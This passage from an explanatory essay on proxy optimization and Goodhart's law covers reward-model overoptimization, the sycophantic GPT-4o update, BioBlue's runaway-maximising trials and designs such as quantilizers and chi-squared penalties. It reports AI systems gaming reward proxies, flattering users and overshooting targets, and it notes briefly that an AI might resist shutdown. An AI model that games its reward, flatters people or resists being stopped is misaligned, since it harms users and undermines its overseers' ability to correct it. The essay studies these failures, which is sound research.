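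### Goods that rise together

The most serious objection to the theorem's pessimistic conclusion is that good things often come together. A teacher who raises test scores by teaching well may also make students more curious. In such cases, a system can't raise the measured good without also raising the missing one, so the proof fails because it requires being able to cut one and keep the other.

Even a weak link between *x* and *y* can prevent most of the harm. In the 100-unit example, suppose that every unit spent on *x* also produces some *y*. The system still spends everything on *x*, but that spending now produces some *y* too.

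| *y* produced by each unit spent on *x* | Final *x* and *y* | True value, √x + √y | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 0 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 and 1 | 11 | 14.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 and 10 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 and 50 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

If each unit spent on *x* also produces 0.01 of *y*, people end up slightly better off than at the start, when true value was 10.95. Once each unit produces about 0.38 of *y*, spending everything on *x* is the best policy, so optimizing the incomplete proxy loses no true value. People can end up better off even when neither good has value without the other. If true value is √(xy) and each unit produces 0.1 of *y*, they end at 31.6, slightly above their starting value of 30 but well below the best possible 52.7.

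Wang and Huang acknowledge that links like this reduce the neglect of missing features, but say that some neglect remains if the links are imperfect. In this example, however, the neglect disappears once each unit of *x* brings 0.38 units of *y*, well short of a full unit. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how strong the link is and whether it survives optimization.

Neth warns that correlations between features are fragile. Two goods may have gone together only because of how people usually produced them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Scores and learning probably rise together across ordinary classrooms, but she had found a way to raise scores without improving learning.

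A system that searches through many methods may find such a way even if it offers only a small advantage. Suppose the usual method produces 1 unit of *x* and 0.5 of *y* per unit of resources, while a new method produces 1.05 of *x* and no *y*. A system that maximises *x* will switch to the new method, which raises the proxy from 100 to 105 but lowers true value from 17.1 to 10.2. Data collected while everyone used the usual method would show *x* and *y* as perfectly correlated.

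## What has happened when measures of human preference were pushed hard?

Desire and appetite are proxies too. They normally lead animals to food, water and company, which are good for them. But people have found ways to trigger desire directly, and have made foods that appetite regulates poorly. Engineers have since built systems that optimize hard for clicks, ratings and learned reward scores. In several of these cases, researchers recorded what happened to the people, the animals or the quality of the answers.

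### Electrodes in the brain

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would press a lever for a small electric current in certain parts of the brain, some of them more than a thousand times an hour. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. A year earlier, Valenstein and Beer had reported that rats with food and stimulation available all day for weeks kept eating and sleeping and maintained their weight. The starvation therefore depended partly on the time limit, which made the rats give up food to get stimulation.

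A few people have had similar electrodes. The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, reported in 1963 on a man with epilepsy who could choose between buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. The man said some of them felt good, but the one he pressed most often gave him the frustrating sense of almost recalling a memory. In 1972 Charles Moan and Heath described a gay man they were trying to make heterosexual, in an experiment that later became notorious. He pressed his button up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when they disconnected him. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

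These cases show that a person can keep pursuing a signal while the rest of their life gets worse, but not how often this would happen. All of these patients were ill, doctors are more likely to publish unusual cases, and nobody compared the patients with similar people who had no electrode. The number of button presses also doesn't measure how much pleasure anyone felt.

### Wanting without liking

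The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that animals can want something intensely without enjoying it, because wanting and liking depend on different brain systems. Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. According to *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, animals with extensive damage to their dopamine neurons stop seeking food but still show these signs of pleasure. Conversely, Berridge and Valenstein found in 1991 that stimulating the hypothalamus could make rats eat eagerly, but the rats' faces showed no more pleasure than before, and sometimes more disgust.

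In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes the brain's liking circuits as small and fragile and its wanting circuits as large and robust. He suggests this may be why people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures.

Wanting corresponds roughly to decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in choices, and liking to experienced utility. A proxy trained only on choices may therefore measure wanting rather than liking. For Heath's patient with epilepsy, it would have ranked the frustrating button first. Most of the evidence comes from rats, whose pleasure researchers infer from facial expressions, and the human findings are more preliminary. But if Berridge is right, choices and pleasure could diverge most when something stimulates wanting unusually strongly, and a system that optimised for people's choices would tend to find such things.

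### Eating more without enjoying it more

People can normally tell from their appetite when they have eaten enough. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested how well this works with ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from ingredients that home cooks rarely use. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They ate as much as they liked of an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed diet for the other two, in random order.

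Researchers compared an ultra-processed diet with another diet, and matched the meals they served for total calories, sugar, salt, fibre and the balance of fat, protein and carbohydrate, according to *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that people ate about 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other, yet rated the two diets as equally pleasant.

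*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* attributes the extra eating of ultra-processed food to how fast people ate and how many calories each gram contained. (The researchers had matched calories per gram only with the drinks included, so the solid food could still differ.) The paper points out that people's ratings did not show that the food tasted unusually good or was unusually unfilling. If this explanation is correct, people stopped eating at about the point where they normally would, judging by how the meal felt, but by then they had taken in more energy.

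Hall's trial is good evidence of cause and effect over two weeks, but later trials have had less dramatic results. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* reports a trial that gave 55 adults in England two eight-week diets, both of which followed national nutrition advice. They lost about 2.1% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.1% on ultra-processed food. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes another trial in which 43 men took in about the same energy on both kinds of diet, though nobody objectively checked that they ate only what the researchers gave them. According to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, none of the main feeding trials has lasted longer than eight weeks. Appetite seems to be much worse at regulating how much people eat of some foods than of others, and the label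 "ultra-processed" only roughly identifies those foods.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies commonly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by sharing or lingering on them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets.

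| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users valued its choices only slightly more than the most recent tweets, and they valued its political choices less. The tweets it chose also made them feel worse about their political opponents. Engagement still had some value as a proxy, since users felt a little happier reading the tweets the algorithm chose, though they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

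Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as before, so stated preference is a different proxy with its own flaw. The comparison used only about 20 tweets per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform that could choose from millions of tweets might get different results.

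A user's rating of a tweet doesn't measure whether the whole service makes their life better, so economists have tested this by paying people to stop using social media. In an experiment that Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2020, the typical Facebook user wanted about $100 to deactivate their account for four weeks. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to do it. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with those who stayed. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations compared with one week without it. The same comparison for Instagram showed an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations.

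People demanded a substantial sum to give up something that, on average, made them feel slightly worse. They may have misjudged how much they would miss it, or valued things that a wellbeing survey doesn't capture, such as keeping up with the news.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found another reason. American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. Much of TikTok's value to them seems to have been in not being left out, just as people became more willing to enter the experience machine when their friends were going too. A company that counted only users and hours would not see that people were staying partly for this reason.

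### A reward model pushed too far

Language models offer a cleaner test because experimenters can control how hard they push the measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its gold score.

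At first both scores rose. As the pressure increased, the smaller model's score kept climbing, but the gold score peaked and fell. When the system generated *n* answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the gold score fitted this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, which for this method is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then found that it also held up to 60,000.

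The decline can be very slow. Suppose the gold score peaks when *n* is 1,000. The formula then gives the following gains.

| Answers to choose from | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 91% |
| 1 billion | 32% |
| 50 billion | 0% |

Choosing among 60,000 answers would still capture most of the benefit. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move it much further from the original. The gold score again rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, and did not raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from the original.

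Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization than a smaller one, but its score peaked after about the same amount of optimization.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model was itself a proxy for people. The experiment shows what happens when one reward model imitates another, and the peak for human judges could come earlier or later.

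### Later work on the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in language models trained directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, although the judge was again a machine, GPT-4. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before training has gone through all the data once.

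More data pushes the peak back, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly like this, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, more pressure adds nothing, because the data contain no further information about which answers are best. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The researchers tested this with a much larger gold model than Gao's and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57% for a straight line, but plain log *M* fitted almost as well. They have not yet tested the formula with human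 judges.

Developers can also collect new judgements as the model changes, so that the data cover the kind of answers it now gives. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this and found that each round of retraining reduced overoptimisation, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy on the best answers matters most, and that its average accuracy over all answers matters much less.

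It is unclear how inevitable the decline is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a rise followed by a fall is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that generate several answers and choose among them. That conclusion must depend on assumptions about the errors, since independent, normally distributed errors produce no fall, and Gui and colleagues found few declines in real reward models.

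A developer would ideally predict the peak before reaching it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, came closer to this by using real human ratings. Their method takes a set of answers that several people have rated and estimates two numbers, *A* and *B*:

gain in human rating ≈ A√K + B × K

*A* measures how well the proxy agrees with people, and a negative *B* means that the gains are starting to level off. Forecasts using both were more accurate than forecasts using *A* alone. But Choi and colleagues tested them only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, which is less than the 0.19 that comes from picking the better of two answers. They make no forecast for strong optimization, and they warn that a negative *B* doesn't predict a collapse. When they trained a model, the gain was about half of what idealised optimization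 would have achieved at the same KL divergence.

Keeping the KL divergence small does not guarantee safety either. In the legal-reasoning experiment, where the proxy rewarded citations and jargon, training made the model much less accurate. The reward during training suggested only that the model had failed to improve, but further tests in *Better Call Reward* found that its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 questions it had not trained on. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and went from wrong to right on only 4. In a separate test with 84 questions, accuracy dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of the 476-step run, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01.

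### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered its users. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

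OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful on its own, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company initially assessed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings also sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

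OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

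This is the best-known failure of a preference proxy in a widely used AI product. The account comes from OpenAI, which has the most information about what happened but is explaining its own mistake. OpenAI did not publish how much each change contributed, or measure whether the update left people worse off, so we can't plot true value against optimization pressure here as Gao and colleagues did for their case. But it shows that asking users directly doesn't solve the problem, because a person can enjoy an answer at the time and be worse off for following it.

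### Do language models know when to stop?

A system could also go wrong by pursuing more of something even when its instructions and rewards make clear that there can be too much. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, a model had to keep a randomly drifting quantity near a target for 100 steps, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. After each step, the model saw the current level and a reward that fell if the level was too high or too low.

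Both models managed this well with one quantity. With two, they often did well for a while and then kept increasing one quantity far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini supplied 10 units of the second quantity, then 15, 20 and 25, and kept raising the amount with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was supplying 325 units at once, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. Yet on the last step, when the first quantity was 6 units too low, the model supplied exactly 6, so it could evidently still read the numbers and correct one of the quantities.

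In another task, a model divided 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first goal, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models explicitly to balance the goals helped a lot, though some trials still failed.

The harm from such a failure depends on how value changes with quantity. If value were the sum of the square roots of the two totals, Haiku's lopsided result would be only 9% worse than an even split. If value instead peaked at a certain level, as it does with body temperature, overshooting by 11,000 units would be fatal.

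The researchers suspect that language models have an underlying bias towards maximising a single thing without limit. They also offer a simpler explanation, that a model copies the pattern of its own recent actions. The sequence 10, 15, 20, 25 looks a lot like such copying. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives this second explanation some independent support, since it found that language models make more mistakes in long tasks when their earlier mistakes are still in the context. An experimenter could test the two explanations by hiding or replacing the record of past actions. The model should then recover if it was copying itself, but not if it has a bias towards maximising.

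*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* presents selected failures without overall scores, and each model had only ten trials per task, so the paper is a poor guide to how common the failures are. In a blog post about the results, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta make a weaker claim than the paper does, saying that the models neglected the other quantity only sometimes. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks, so they may not fail in the same way.

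*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested satiation in simple reinforcement-learning programs in a grid world. Each program had three needs and earned a reward equal to how much it reduced them, so its total reward could never exceed the need it started with. The programs learned to collect this limited reward without solving the task it was supposed to help with, even though solving the task would have earned more than the satiation reward ever could. Limiting how much reward a system can collect does not tie that reward to the right outcome.

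Other researchers have tried to measure what language models themselves prefer. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and switched the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards the first. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that:

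P(model picks A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. To compare different amounts of a good, the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities. Because such a curve has no satiation point, the fit can't show whether the models have one. Stated choices may also differ from behaviour. A model could say that it prefers a balanced outcome and still exceed the target in a task like BioBlue's.

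### Wrong curves, missing goods and plain errors

Not all of these failures are evidence about the shape of human preferences. Some of the proxies may have had the wrong shape, while others left something out or were wrong about particular outcomes.

The length of AI answers is probably the clearest example of a wrong curve. People tend to prefer the longer of two answers, so a model trained on their choices learns to write more. Longer answers account for much of the measured gain from this training, according to research cited in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). A few more sentences often improve a short answer, but people don't want answers to keep getting longer without limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models extended the preference for length further beyond their data than larger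 ones did. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization, so length can't be the only cause.

Hall's food trial also fits this description if we treat appetite as a proxy for how much energy a person needs. Eating more is beneficial only up to a point, and people ate past it. But they may have done so because their sense of fullness barely responded to how many calories each gram of food contained, in which case the problem was information missing from the signal.

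The legal model is a simple case of a missing good, since its proxy did not reward correct answers. Engagement ranking similarly left out whether people wanted the political posts they reacted to. The starving rats' system of desire normally responds to food, but the electrode bypassed it. None of these cases shows whether people can have too much accuracy, conversation or pleasure.

In BioBlue's runaway trials, the rewards shown to the models had the right shape and covered both quantities, so the failures came from the models' behaviour, not from the proxy. In Gao's experiment, the smaller reward models rated some answers wrongly, but the published scores don't show whether they had extended a trend too far, missed a feature or made unrelated mistakes.

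The GPT-4o update could be either of the first two. Agreement may be good for people in small amounts and bad in large ones, while the thumbs-up signal kept rewarding more of it. Or agreement may have been harmless in itself but crowded out honest advice. A developer could test this by randomly giving users answers that contain the same honest advice but differ in warmth and praise, then asking weeks later how things had turned out. If people did worse with the most flattering answers, the curve for agreement would have a peak.

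## How can a system be built when the curve is unknown at the extremes?

An experimenter can vary how much a chatbot praises people and find out whether too much is bad for them, but nobody can test a lifespan of 500 years this way. Developers who want a system to handle such extremes well have to design it without knowing the curve. Some proposed designs put a guess about the curve into the system's objective. Others keep the system close to what people have already tried, or let people correct it as it goes.

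### Building in diminishing returns

Armstrong listed four conditions under which people shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart's law. The system should average over many possible reward functions instead of maximising the most likely one. The right function should be among them, and the system shouldn't give it a low probability just because it is complicated. The designers should normalise the functions, rescaling them so that their scores are comparable. If people's real preferences have diminishing returns, the system's model should include those diminishing returns explicitly.

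Normalization matters because some functions give high scores more easily than others, and a system that averages raw scores will favor the functions with the largest scores. Suppose a system can divide 100 units between two goods, *a* and *b*, and assigns equal probability to people wanting only *a* or only *b*. Both goods have square-root returns, but the first function uses larger numbers, so the scores are 1,000√*a* and √*b*. Maximizing the average leaves about 0.0001 units for *b*. If both scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the system splits the units equally.

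Rescaling doesn't show how value behaves at the extremes, though. When a system averaged the two income curves, the logarithm accounted for 93% of the value gained by going from $1 billion to $2 billion. If we rescale the curves so that both rise by the same amount between $15,000 and $1 billion, the logarithm still accounts for 87%. The designers also have to know how fast returns diminish, which one commenter on Armstrong's post thought would be especially hard to predict.

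Developers can also bend a reward model's scores after training it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced each score *r* with:

new score = log [1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))]

Here *r_ref* is the score of a reference answer that the developer considers good enough. The new score is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference. Well below the reference, the new score rises almost in a straight line. Above the reference, it flattens quickly and never exceeds zero. Raising the original score from the reference to five points above adds 0.69 to the new score, and raising it from five points above to fifty adds less than 0.01.

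Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, training on the original scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. Training on the new scores multiplies it by only 1.01. The new scores also discourage a model from making up for weakness in one quality with strength in another. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The two answers have the same total under the original scores, but training on the new scores favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

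In experiments with a small language model, Wang and colleagues found that the new scores produced better answers at every level of KL divergence and reduced reward hacking, although the judges were other language models. But the developer decides where the curve flattens. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the original model's answers, and the data did not show that improvements beyond that point were worth little to people.

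The method also keeps every answer in the same order, so it can't correct a proxy that ranks worse answers higher. In the earlier example of a good whose value peaks at 10 units, the straight-line proxy would still favour 30 units after any such change. But a penalty or a competing good could more easily outweigh the flattened gains, which might stop the system sooner.

### Targets and minimum levels

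Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one, which he called satisficing. A system could do the same, but "good enough" can cover very different outcomes. Suppose the data on the peaked good run from 0 to 4 units, and the designer asks for a predicted value of at least 3.3, which the straight line reaches at about 4 units. Every amount from 4 to 30 qualifies. If the system picks one of them at random, the average true value is −0.3, slightly worse than supplying nothing. Asking for exactly 4 units gives a true value of 3.2. MIRI also objects that a satisficing system might build a maximiser because that is an effective way to reach its goal.

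*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes SITAlign, a method that maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires the others only to reach a threshold. SITAlign works while a language model is writing and doesn't require retraining the model. At each step, it takes ten candidates for the next word or part of a word and estimates how the finished answer would score on each reward. It then chooses among the candidates by a weighted total of these scores, with a penalty for departing from the original model. A secondary reward gets no weight if the answer is already expected to clear its threshold.

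The researchers chose the harmlessness threshold by having GPT-4 classify answers with scores ranging from −36 to 0. It classified more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 as harmless. With a threshold of −12, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximised a weighted sum of both rewards, but the other method did better on harmlessness. When the researchers raised the threshold, helpfulness fell, and harmlessness rose slightly before levelling off.

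GPT-4 helped set the threshold and also judged the results, so the test was not very independent. The threshold applies to an expected score, so individual answers can still fall below it. A threshold at which up to a tenth of answers are harmful would also be far too low for severe harms. SITAlign places no ceiling on helpfulness, because it assumes that people can have enough of the secondary goods but not of helpfulness. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

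A system may also seem to meet a minimum in its training data but miss it in use. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) therefore require a deliberately pessimistic estimate of each secondary objective to clear its minimum. They are less worried about errors in the main objective, which only has to rank answers correctly.

Requiring a minimum amount of something the proxy leaves out can prevent much of the damage. In the example with 100 units and a true value of √*x* + √*y*, maximising *x* alone lowered true value from 10.95 to 10. If the designer requires at least 30 units of *y*, the system chooses 70 units of *x* and 30 of *y*, for a true value of 13.8 out of a possible 14.1. Even a minimum of one unit of *y* keeps people as well off as they were at the start. The designer needs to know that *y* matters and be able to measure it, but doesn't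 need to know its curve.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design that needs no list of what matters. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

If a quantilizer samples from the top 10% of a trusted distribution of actions, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in that distribution, so the expected harm can be at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. MIRI reports that Taylor proved quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

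Suppose the true values of ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the proxy ranks these plans correctly. But one plan in 10,000 is a disaster worth −1,000, and the proxy ranks the disasters above all other plans.

| Plans the system picks from | Chance of disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 4.9 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 8.5 |
| Top 1% | 1% | −0.1 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | −91 |
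| Highest-scoring plan only | 100% | −1,000 |

Keeping about the top 14% of plans is best here, but a designer would need to know how common and how bad the disasters are to work that out. If each disaster were worth −10,000, keeping the top 10% would give an average of −0.5, compared with 4 for picking from all the plans. A quantilizer doesn't need a curve for very large benefits, but how well it works depends on how bad the worst outcomes are.

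The limit on harm also weakens when a system makes many decisions. If it picks from the top 10% twice in a row, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and after ten decisions a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of trusted distribution. If people in that distribution would almost never hand a decision to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either, but for the same reason it will rarely find a very good plan that hardly anyone would have tried.

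### The chi-squared limit

A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single action can become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, limit an average instead. They start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* in the situations it leads to. They measure how far a new policy departs from it with the chi-squared divergence:

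χ² = average of (new probability / old probability) − 1

The average is over the situations and actions that the new policy produces. They then proved that:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. If the right-hand side is above zero, people are certain to be better off than under the reference policy. If a developer can't get it above zero, the system can keep the reference policy and do no harm. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any improvement is possible.

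The result holds whatever shape the value curve has outside the ordinary range. If a policy does something the reference policy never does, its χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Doing familiar things much more often than the reference policy also raises χ². If a system keeps only the top 10% of outcomes, each becomes ten times as likely, so χ² is 9. The next table shows how strong the correlation must be for the theorem to guarantee any gain, assuming that proxy scores are normally distributed.

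| Outcomes kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 999 | 3.37 | 0.994 |

These requirements are strict because the theorem allows for the worst case. If true value and the proxy were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, keeping the top 10% by proxy score would raise average true value by 1.4 standard deviations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any increase in this case.

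The chi-squared penalty does catch rare, extreme behaviour that the usual KL penalty misses. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the two models that occasionally produced enormous scores had KL divergences of only 0.13 and 0.00002, but χ² is about 10,000 for both. (The theorem itself doesn't cover that example, because the errors have infinite variance.)

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations a system ends up in, as well as to its choices. In a simulation of diabetes care, a system gave slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy. Its choices looked similar to the policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

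Each proxy used to test the method had a known flaw. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed, so the system blocked motorway slip roads to keep the main road moving. The pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions, and the diabetes proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to patients' health. The table shows the true reward, which can be compared only within a row.

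| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalised systems achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and diabetes care, but only 11% in the pandemic. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who couldn't measure true reward would have to guess that strength.

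### Revising the proxy and knowing when to stop

All these designs could use a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed changing the proxy as conditions change. They define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra true value people get from spending one more unit of resources on it:

sensitivity = (change in value per unit of the feature) / (change in cost per unit of the feature)

At regular intervals, a person gives the system a new proxy containing the features with the highest sensitivity. In the 100-unit example, with 70 units of *x* and 30 of *y*, the sensitivities are 0.060 and 0.091, so the proxy should reward *y*. As the system moves resources from *x* to *y*, the two sensitivities become equal at 50 units each, which is the best possible split. If nobody replaces the proxy in time, the system keeps moving resources until *x* has none left.

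The proof that this improves true value assumes that returns are diminishing or constant, that the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it, and that the system doesn't waste resources. Without the last assumption, the system could destroy a large amount of *y* for a tiny gain in *x*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that someone guarding against that worst case should switch the system off immediately, for a gain of zero. They also proved that the process reaches the best possible state if the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features and the system holds all the others constant.

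Neth doubts that anyone could follow this rule. It requires people to measure every feature that might matter and how much each contributes to true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. People may also be unable to hold a feature constant if nobody can measure it.

He suggests a less demanding approach, which he calls "chill optimization". People start with the best proxy they have, stop the system when things get worse, and try to build a better proxy. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling. But Neth has doubts about this too, because the harm may appear late, or something unrelated may cause the decline. True value might also fall from the start, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

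How much harm a delay in stopping the system does depends on the curve. In the 100-unit example, if people stop the system after it has taken 10 units of *y*, true value drops only from 13.8 to 13.4. If people needed at least 25 units of *y* to survive, the same delay would be fatal.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* also shows that correcting a proxy doesn't necessarily undo what a system learned from the old one. In its simulations, the reward model improved most when the researchers trained it on the judgements from every round so far, not just the latest. But a language model that had overoptimised an early reward model often failed to recover when training continued with a better one. Restarting from the original model each round was more reliable, though it limited how far the model could improve. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds.

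### What caution costs

A system that stops early gives up any further benefit. If it could raise a household's income from $250,000 to $1 billion but didn't, the household would miss out on 14.7 points of happiness on a 100-point scale under the logarithmic curve, and 4.1 points under the curve with ρ = 1.26. If happiness stopped rising at $250,000, the household would miss out on nothing.

The stakes are much larger for humanity's whole future. On the unbounded views that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, stopping permanently at a common-sense utopia would give up almost all the possible value, while on some bounded views it would give up little. People lose much less from a limit they can raise later than from a permanent one, because the only loss comes from the delay.

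The peaked good shows why a temporary limit can be a sensible compromise. The data cover 0 to 4 units. Suppose three curves seem equally plausible beyond 4 units.

| Curve beyond 4 units | True value at 4 | At 10 | At 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising in a straight line | 3.3 | 8.1 | 24.1 |
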